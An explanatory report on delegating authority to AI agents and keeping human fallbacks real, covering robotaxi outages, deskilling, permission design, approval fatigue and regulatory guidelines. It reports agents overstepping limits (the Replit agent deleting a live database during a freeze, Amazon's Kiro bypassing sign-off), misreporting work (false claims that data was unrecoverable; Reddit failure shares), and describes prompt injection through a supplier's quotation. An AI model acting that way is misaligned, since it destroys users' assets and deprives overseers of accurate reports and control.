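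Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat described three common ways such systems fail. In one, called decompensation, the system uses up its reserves faster than it can replace them, and its early success hides the danger. Suppose the grid company's agent discharges the battery to relieve a line while demand keeps rising. The operator sees a normal reading for twenty minutes, then the battery runs out and the line overloads. She could have acted sooner if her screen had also shown how much the agent was doing to keep the reading normal. City fire services face the same problem. A commander who waits until he definitely needs more crews has asked for them too late, so he tries to keep some in reserve.

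People and machines can also each do something sensible and together make matters worse. Stopping at a dark junction was a cautious choice for a robotaxi, but some robotaxis were blocking others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

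Other systems keep doing what used to work after it stops working. Waymo's confirmations suited a small fleet, but the company revised them only after they failed in a large one.

The revision does not help with other kinds of problems. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the company paused its service there again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Fixing each problem after it occurs is necessary, but it makes the cars more reliable only in situations that are already known. Handling the next surprise will still require spare staff and someone allowed to depart from the procedure.

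### Cascading failures

In a cascading failure, one breakdown sets off the next. The fire knocked out the signals, which led to more requests than the staff could handle, and the stalled cars delayed firefighters on their way to the fire.

Suppose each vehicle that stops causes *k* others to stop, on average, by blocking their way or taking up staff time. If *k* is below 1 and 100 vehicles stop at the start, the total is

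100/(1 − *k*).

That is 200 vehicles if *k* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the stoppages continue until hardly any vehicles are left to stop. Small reductions in *k* help most when it is high. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps by having cars wait at the kerb instead of in the junction, would halve the total to 500.

Cascades can also develop slowly, through changes in people's attention and skill. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a chain that begins with unclear authority. People start clicking buttons passively, lose track of the situation, and over the years lose the skill to step in. When several agents work together, the output of one often becomes the input of another, so an error can grow before anyone notices. The paper draws these links from research in different fields and does not test the whole chain. But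 the last step, the loss of skill, was already a concern long before modern AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what automation leaves for people to do in industrial plants. She observed that designers automate partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

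People are bad at monitoring a machine because they can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also get worse at taking over from it, because skills fade without use. Yet the operator needs more skill than before, since the machine usually stops when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge warned that the automation of her day relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

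Suppose ten operators at the grid company deal with 1,000 overloads a year, or 100 each. If the company introduces an agent that handles 99% of them, each operator gets one a year, and it is likely to be among the hardest. If the agent improves to 99.9%, each operator gets one every ten years. The better the agent becomes, the more the company has to spend on practice with simulated overloads if it still wants to rely on its operators. Bainbridge called it the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

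### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional's unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software. A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

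| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

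But the study was observational, and other things changed as well. The centres performed 795 of these examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

The result with AI is also odd, because such software usually raises detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, something lowered detection both with and without the software, and a heavier workload could explain that as well as lost skill could. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. A change of habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something, could develop faster and might be easier to reverse.

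Later research has not settled the matter. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) find that most direct studies of people working with AI measure how well they do a task or how much they rely on the AI, and provide little evidence about whether people can cope with disruption.

Some evidence suggests that AI can build skill. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the assistant was down, people who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. These workers were mostly learning a job, whereas the Polish doctors had mastered theirs. The assistant also suggested wording that a worker could remember and reuse, while a doctor learns little from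 a mark on a screen about where to look next time.

### What makes a human fallback real

Many companies' risk registers list "staff will take over manually" as the answer to an AI failure. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this fallback is "fictional" unless the company has the staff, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise it often enough.

Jonathan Shelby, who writes about British financial firms, distinguishes three kinds of dependence on AI. A company may be able to switch to another model or supplier, or to continue at a lower standard with staff or simple rules. If it can do neither, losing the AI means losing the service. A company can move into this last group without any change to its software. In one of Shelby's examples, an AI assistant answers customers' questions, backed by a contact centre with enough people to handle all of them. Suppose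 the assistant handles four-fifths of the questions, and the company cuts the centre from 200 people to 40 to save money. The register still lists the centre as the fallback, but the centre can now handle only a fifth of the questions.

Another supplier may not help either if its model runs on the same cloud service or every other customer switches to it on the same day. Firms that rely on one popular model can all lose it at once, just as the robotaxis all lost their traffic lights.

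An AI system can also get worse without stopping, which Shelby calls silent degradation. For example, after a lender starts serving a new group of customers, its model may keep scoring applications on time while its scores for them become less and less accurate. Monitoring that checks only whether the model responds will miss the problem, and nobody will start the fallback. The lender therefore needs an accuracy audit with a threshold set in advance, like the one for the grid company's agent.

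The framework is untested, and Shelby's cases are stylised examples from finance, but it is still a useful check on Waymo's arrangements. Waymo had remote staff who did this work every day, so their skill had not lapsed, but it lacked the capacity for a surge. Shelby's condition that the fallback be "staffed" is only useful if the company also says how many simultaneous failures the fallback is staffed to handle.

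Drills can show whether the other conditions hold. Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing periods when the AI is unavailable or gives poor results, and occasionally setting tasks without it to check whether people are learning or losing skill. They also warn against sending every hard case to the same specialist, because a team that looks well coordinated may then depend on one person. One drill is unlikely to be enough. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of general workplace resilience training in which the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training and 0.07 at later follow-up.

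The grid company could switch off the agent without warning during a simulated storm and leave whoever is on shift to respond. It would record how long they took to regain control, how many mistakes they made and how many lines each person could handle. If one operator can manage four overloads an hour and the storm brings twelve, the company needs three operators who can reach the control room quickly, or a simple automatic controller for the overloads its staff can't handle. The drill should also include a call to the supplier's emergency number, since San Francisco's dispatchers learned how long Waymo took to answer only when they needed its help.

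Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) quotes Mayor Lurie making a similar demand: "Prove it before you deploy it." Nobody can rehearse a real earthquake, but a company could replay the requests of 20 December with twice as many cars, some of its staff unreachable and several roads closed. This test could provide good evidence that a company is unprepared, but not proof that it can handle anything that might happen.

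### Which skills are worth keeping?

Practice and spare capacity are expensive. Suppose drills and extra operators cost the grid company €200,000 a year. If the agent fails in a storm, practised operators limit the damage to €1 million, while unpractised ones let it reach €5 million. The spending pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is above

€200,000/(€5,000,000 − €1,000,000) = 5%,

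or once in twenty years. The weakness of this calculation is that the chance of an event nobody has planned for is very hard to estimate. But the same practised operators would be useful in many different emergencies, so the company can add up the chances of all of them and does not have to guess which will come.

Drills can also harm other people. If software helps doctors find more adenomas, switching it off one day a week for practice means they will miss some in real patients. A hospital could avoid this by testing doctors on recorded examinations, although spotting an adenoma in a recording is easier than finding one while steering the camera.

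People have rightly abandoned many skills that machines made unnecessary. Few accountants can now add long columns of figures by hand as quickly as their predecessors could, and this does no harm, because an accountant whose computer breaks can borrow another one. Making every profession preserve its old methods in case the new ones fail would be wasteful. Practising a skill that nobody will need also leaves less time for learning to use the AI well.

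An organisation can misjudge which skills it will need. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars after satellite navigation became standard, then brought the training back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. A sextant would still work if jamming disabled a ship's satellite receivers, including any backups.

It therefore seems safe to let a skill decline if a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason can do the work, or if the work can wait until someone repairs the machine. Even then, people may need the skill to notice when the machine is wrong. Routine colonoscopies can usually wait a few days, so a hospital might reasonably let its doctors' unaided detection skills decline. It would then have to postpone examinations when the software is down, rather than carry on as if its doctors were still as good without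 it.

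## How is authority given to AI agents at work?

In an office, an AI agent's authority often comes from a page of instructions and a few account settings. How much damage the agent can do depends on that authority, while spare staff and drills limit the damage after it fails.

Suppose the grid company also uses an agent to order spare parts. The agent's language model produces text, and the software around the model turns some of that text into requests to other systems, such as to look up a price or pay an invoice. Each of those systems checks whether the agent's account has permission, then carries out the request or refuses it. The company can therefore influence which requests the model makes and separately restrict which requests the other systems accept.

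### From instructions to expiry dates

The purchasing office would probably combine several means of control:

| Means | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Ask before ordering anything above €5,000" | The model's own compliance |
| Access right | The agent can read stock records but not change them | The stock system |
| Spending limit | Payments above €5,000 fail | The payment system |
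| Approval request | An order from a new supplier waits for the purchasing manager | The software that runs the agent, and the manager's attention |
| Expiry date | Access to supplier contracts ends on Friday | The system that issues the access |

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines types of delegation that access-control software could check automatically. It includes two further restrictions. A depth limit caps how many times an agent's authority can be passed on, so the purchasing agent might use a translation agent that could not bring in another agent. Group delegation takes effect only if several people approve it, such as two out of three managers.

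Expiry dates are useful because permissions tend to last longer than they're needed. If the agent needs the supplier contracts for two hours a month but can open them at any time, its access lasts about 365 times as long as necessary, and anyone who hijacks the agent can also open them at any time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes digital credentials that tie an agent's actions to a responsible person and limit its budget and time. The paper includes mathematical proofs of some security properties, but a credential can't ensure that the responsible person has the time or information to supervise the agent.

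As Engin pointed out, authority is also distinct from autonomy, which is how independently an agent works. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) measured autonomy in a simulated supply chain. Greater autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest, and its overall link with costs was weak. This was only a simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that more autonomy brings better results.

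### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

An instruction makes some requests less likely but can't block them. Suppose the model obeys the €5,000 instruction 99.9% of the time, and the instruction applies in 3,000 cases a year. The company should expect about three unauthorised orders a year, and has only about a 5% chance of a year without any. If the payment system rejects such orders, none will go through unless the agent can change the system's settings or find another way to pay.

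The model also receives both the company's instructions and other people's documents as text. A supplier's quotation could contain hidden instructions to pay a different bank account, and the model might follow them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, worries more about this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, than about accidental damage. The company could tell the agent to ignore instructions in quotations, but an attacker can keep rewording the hidden text until it works. A payment system that accepts only approved bank accounts would reject payments to any other account, however the hidden text was worded.

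However, a limit covers only what the connected system can measure. The payment system can't detect that a €4,000 pump is the wrong model. The agent could also place 40 orders of €4,900 each and spend €196,000 without exceeding the per-order limit, so the company needs a monthly limit as well. The company still has to give the agent instructions for matters of judgement, but it should set the limits so that it can afford the result if the agent ignores those instructions.

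### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder who was using the agent to build an application. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a freeze on changes was in force at the time, and that the agent later said it had acted without permission. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He recovered it anyway, but he could easily have believed the agent and given up.

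The agent had legitimate access to the database because it needed one to build the application. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the database didn't enforce a rule that the agent's account could read live data during a freeze but not change or delete it. Replit then began automatically separating live databases from those used for development, so this protection no longer depended on an instruction in the conversation. A company could also require a second person to approve deletions and keep a backup that the agent has no permission to access.

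A rule requiring approval can also fail if the agent's account lets it bypass the rule. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI. Even if that explanation is right, the agent should have had its own account, with only the permissions it needed to fix the bug.

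Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent led the work. What people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on the agent's setup, so the same model could fail harmlessly in one company and disastrously in another. The databases rely on publicly reported cases and don't count the times when agents worked well, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

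### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a general framework for deciding what to delegate and on what terms. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The parties must have clear roles and boundaries, a clear understanding of what the delegator wants, and some basis for trusting each other. Either party can be a person or an AI, so the definition also covers an agent that assigns work to people.

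The framework lists eleven properties of a task. Three of them bear most directly on how much authority to give:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how serious the consequences of failure would be.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. An agent can discard a draft email but can't take back one it has sent.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. Tests can check a piece of code, while open-ended research is much harder to assess.

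Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For critical tasks, they would grant access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. The purchasing agent could always draft orders, but it would need fresh permission to pay a new supplier. If it passed part of its work to another agent, it could hand over only the permissions that part required. An agent would automatically lose its permissions if its record suddenly worsened or it showed signs of suspicious behaviour.

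If nobody can verify the result of a task, the framework recommends splitting the task until each part can be checked. The company could split "find the best transformer supplier" into listing the manufacturers that meet the specification, comparing prices and checking delivery records. This helps show where judgement is needed, but someone still has to weigh a low price against a poor delivery record, and that judgement may be as hard to verify as the original task.

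Tomašev and colleagues also borrow two ideas from research on human organisations. Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, it is the number one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, which depends on the task. An authority gradient is a large difference in authority, experience or ability that hinders communication. A junior doctor may keep quiet about a senior colleague's mistake, and an agent trained to be agreeable may carry out a bad order without objecting. The senior party may also assume that the junior one knows more than it does and give it vague instructions.

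The framework is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. *AESP* (2026), which sets out a protocol for agents that make economic transactions, describes the framework as conceptual and says it leaves implementation open. *AESP* matches each part of the framework to a technical mechanism, but this does not test whether people would remain in control.

Some parts have support from other fields. Researchers have studied span of control in human organisations and authority gradients in aviation and medicine, and temporary, narrow permissions are ordinary practice in computer security. None of this establishes how many AI agents one person can supervise. The most speculative part is a market in which agents would bid for tasks, put down deposits and build reputations. The most direct evidence concerns the warning that people who receive too many approval requests will stop examining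 them, which Anthropic has since tested on its coding agent.

### Ambiguity, risk and a named owner

Managers usually want something simpler than eleven properties. The Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offers a matrix with two dimensions in MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing. Ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision would do, including how hard it would be to reverse. Together they give four classes of decision, which the briefing illustrates with the telecommunications company One New Zealand:

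| Class | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns | Selecting groups of customers for marketing |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the problem together, and people monitor the AI's work | Producing ideas for marketing campaigns |
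| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and remain accountable, with support from AI | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The matrix separates two kinds of high-risk decision that companies might otherwise treat alike. One New Zealand lets agents upgrade customers' plans because the correct answer is usually clear, even though mistakes are costly. Its leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to determine which cases an agent could handle. They also introduce agents to small groups of customers first. A company could enforce the pricing rule by having the billing system supply every price, so the agent never writes one itself.

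A decision can also change class as an agent gains authority. Marketing staff at One New Zealand first asked agents for ideas, which the staff could discard. They are now developing agents that run entire campaigns and adapt them to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. The company would therefore need to reassess an agent when its permissions change, even if the model stays the same.

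The matrix leaves out verifiability, although two decisions with the same ambiguity and risk can differ greatly in how soon anyone notices a mistake. A customer may spot a wrong price on the next bill, but a company that wrongly rejects a job applicant may never learn of its mistake.

One New Zealand was running more than fifty agents in early 2026, and none goes into use without a named business owner who is accountable for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled financial records, while a finance manager in the AI team worked with engineers to develop it and look after it day to day. This arrangement makes someone with the power to change or stop the agent accountable for it, and has someone with the time and knowledge supervise it daily. The briefing doesn't give an example of an owner who stopped an agent or answered for a serious mistake, so it is hard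 to tell how well the arrangement works when an agent goes wrong.

The evidence comes from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in 2025 and 2026, although the caption to the matrix gives the number as 29. Executives can explain what they intended, but they may know less about what staff do when an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day. They also have reasons to describe their projects favourably. One New Zealand approved material used in the briefing, and member companies fund the centre's research. The researchers did not compare companies that divide decisions this way with companies that don't, so the interviews can't show that the matrix prevents mistakes. It is still a sensible way to start a discussion.

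### What people do with approval requests

Records of use can fill some of this gap. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. They could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, or by turning the requests off, which is riskier.

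Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users check fewer individual steps but watch for signs of trouble. This is plausible, but people who are still using a product after 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. They may also give the agent harder work, which would call for more interruptions however closely they watched.

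In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model, so the count may miss some safeguards.

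By August 2026, Anthropic was making a different arrangement, called "auto mode", the default for several of its paid plans. An AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company made the change because users had been approving 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

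Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

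The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its new default was safe. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits what other studies of monitoring have found. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

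Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

A classifier is more independent than an instruction to the agent, but it is still an AI model and could share some of the agent's blind spots, much as models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or it lacks context about the agent's environment, and recommends running the agent in isolation. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's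 actions themselves.

### How delegated work goes wrong

Dangerous commands are only a small part of what users complain about. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The study looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do it. A language model sorted the posts. The researchers checked its work on a sample of 95 and found that the model rarely reported a failure that wasn't there, but missed about a third of the real ones.

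The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers divided into 23 types. These include the six most common, along with two that concern when an agent should ask:

| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
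| Used far more resources than the user expected | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

These are shares of reported failures, not of all delegated tasks. People are more likely to post about a dramatic or infuriating failure than a dull one, and the sample leans towards coding communities. Still, approval requests deal with only some of these failures. An agent that runs all night without making progress may never do anything that requires approval, so it needs a limit on time or spending. To catch an agent misreporting its work, the user has to check the files or accounts directly.

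Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Only about half could describe a specific failure from memory, but they recognised many more when shown examples. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the figures are rough. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress, and 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control. The failures they considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice.

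Survey respondents also said what they would change after a failure, and the most common answer, at 36%, was to rewrite the agent's instructions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to suggest new instructions or more checking. Rewriting an instruction is quick and may be enough for a minor annoyance. But after an agent has deleted something it was told to leave alone, another instruction leaves the user exposed to the same risk.

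### Why nobody can approve every step

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 600 actions a day, counting every record it opens and every form it fills in. An employee who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action needs five hours a day, so she can supervise one agent and do little else. Ten agents would need 50 hours of review a day. She could get through all 6,000 actions in five hours by spending three seconds on each, but that is too little time to review them properly. If six actions a day were harmful and she caught 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, she would stop about one every three days and let through 19 for each one she stopped.

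As with the robotaxis' remote staff, the number of agents she can supervise equals the requests she can answer divided by the requests each agent makes. If she has 300 minutes a day and spends two and a half on each request, she can answer 120, enough for ten agents that make 12 requests each. The company therefore has to choose which 12 of the 600 actions are worth her time.

One option is for a person to approve a whole plan instead of each action. The agent might propose to buy 14 switches from three named suppliers for no more than €40,000 by Friday, and the person would make one decision instead of hundreds. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions, which suggests that people examine plans more closely. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, which could explain part of the difference.

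The weakness is that an agent may not keep to the plan, as the 11.5% of failures in the Reddit study suggest. One user complained that the agent "quietly does something else" after approval. The company can prevent some departures by turning the plan into temporary limits, so that the payment system accepts only payments to those three suppliers, up to €40,000, until Friday. The agent could still order the wrong switches, so someone would have to check the order or the delivery.

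The company can also approve a class of actions in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at its edge it asks, and outside it the agent passes the case on or does nothing. Because software often can't be certain that an action satisfies the rules, the agent would act only if

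*P* ≥ α(*R*),

where *P* is the estimated probability that the action satisfies every rule, *R* is how serious the action is, and α is a threshold that never falls as *R* rises. The company might require 90% for a €50 order and 99% for a €5,000 one. As with the confidence threshold for deferral, the rule is only as good as the estimate of *P*.

Approving a class saves the most time, but it removes the chance to notice a case that doesn't belong. People also tend to draw the classes too broadly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. Auto mode now suspends such rules while it is running. The purchasing office could make each approved class expire after three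 months and, before renewing it, have someone check a random sample of the orders that went through without review.

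## What do existing guidelines leave unspecified, and why?

A purchasing manager who has to write rules for an agent will probably start from a published guideline. To be usable, it has to answer eight questions, or at least say who must answer them:

1. Who decides what?
2. When does the AI's judgement stand without a check?
3. Who prevails if a person and the AI disagree?
4. Who is accountable for the result?
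5. What triggers the fallback?
6. Who takes over, how fast, and into what safe state?
7. How does the organisation prove that the fallback works?
8. Who revises the rules, and when?

A guideline can leave an answer open and still be useful. If it requires a hospital to set a maximum takeover time and test it every year, the hospital chooses the number but knows it needs one. If it requires only "appropriate oversight", the hospital may never think about takeover time.

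### Four guidelines and eight questions

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Neither article applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

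The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and meant for any organisation and any kind of AI. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy AI agents. Its May 2026 edition incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

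In November 2025, EASA followed its 2024 concept paper with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for applying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. EASA took comments until August 2026 on the concept paper's third issue, which covers advanced automation (Level 3) and is the last issue planned under its current programme.

In the table, "specified" means the text settles the question for at least some cases. "Delegated" means it leaves the answer to the organisation that builds or uses the AI, and "absent" means it does neither. The aviation column covers the 2024 concept paper and the agency's September 2026 summary of its approach.

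| Question | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | NIST's framework | Singapore's framework | European aviation guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated, with criteria such as reversibility | Delegated, within fixed levels of authority |
| When the AI's judgement stands | Absent, except for biometric matches | Delegated | Delegated, with examples of actions that need approval | Delegated |
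| Who prevails | Specified: the overseer can override | Delegated | Specified for actions that need approval | Specified at Levels 1 and 2: the person can intervene |
| Who is accountable | Delegated: the deployer appoints overseers | Delegated | Specified for the organisation, delegated for individuals | Specified at Levels 1 and 2, open at Level 3 |
| What triggers the fallback | Delegated, with a duty to suspend use in case of risk | Delegated | Delegated, with sample alerts | Delegated |
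| Who takes over, how fast, into what state | Delegated, with no time limit | Delegated, with no time limit | Delegated, but actions are denied if no approver can be reached | Delegated, with no time limit |
| How the fallback is proved | Absent | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated |
| How the rules are revised | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated, with a list of triggers | Delegated |

The AI Act is clearest about conflicts between human overseers and AI systems. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements come close to matching overseers' responsibility with authority and ability. But the articles that set them don't mention the time an overseer needs, so a company could comply and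 still leave its overseers no time to intervene.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The nursing experiment described earlier suggests that awareness is a weak protection. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. A provider could include handovers to people in those tests, but the article does not mention them specifically.

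NIST's framework lists what an organisation should decide, document and demonstrate. The organisation should define the roles of people who work with or oversee AI, document the limits of the system's knowledge, assign responsibility for switching off a system that departs from its intended use, and show that the system can fail safely. These are the right subjects, but a company could meet the first point by writing "the operator supervises the agent" without explaining how the operator should do so. In early 2026, NIST began work on standards for AI agents, starting with security and how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. These standards can help establish which agent placed an order and whether it was allowed to, but not whether a buyer's objection should have stopped the order.

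Singapore's framework is the most practical of the four for an office. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Approvers should get a short request that makes the risk clear, and for high-risk actions they may have to write a justification. Under the framework, people should also not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule would not have prevented the Amazon outage described earlier, in which the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, but IMDA separately advises giving each agent only the access its task requires.

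IMDA's framework suggests denying an action if no approver can be reached, which is a sensible default for a payment but a bad one when a power line is overloaded. The framework also describes a conflict between two agents, one offering refunds to settle complaints and the other blocking large refunds to protect revenue, but gives no rule for which should prevail.

European aviation guidance goes furthest in tying requirements to levels of authority, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the impact on safety is a further criterion. In its September 2026 paper, EASA adds a rule for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be approved to a standard that matches the risk. The rule sensibly links the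 evidence for a tool to the trust placed in it, but it depends on the check being independent, and a checker who has already seen the AI's answer is often not independent.

The same paper lists questions for regulators to ask companies, including whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations and who remains responsible under advanced automation. The second question suggests that the agency does not think there is yet one answer for all such systems.

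Most of the table's cells are marked "delegated", and whoever receives a delegated question can pass it on again. For example, a supplier instructs a hospital to arrange suitable supervision, the hospital assigns this to ward managers, and the managers tell nurses to use their judgement. Each delegation is documented, but the nurse who has to act still has no rule to follow.

### What 361 requirements cover

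More technical documents may contain the missing answers. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, looked for requirements in 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization, as well as research papers. Two researchers read each source and kept only requirements about people and robots working towards a common goal with linked roles. They found 361 and sorted them into 21 types.

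They then tested the types on 448 further requirements from 19 other sources in aviation, emergency response, healthcare, manufacturing, defence and social robotics. The types below bear most closely on sharing decisions, apart from the first two, which are among the largest:

| Subject of the requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot or person must be capable of | 64 | 78 |
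| Support for the person's decisions | 49 | 22 |
| Who is responsible for what | 13 | 16 |
| The robot's own protective actions | 18 | 8 |
| Staying in a safe state | 10 | 7 |
| Recovering from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Overriding or shutting down the robot | 11 | 4 |
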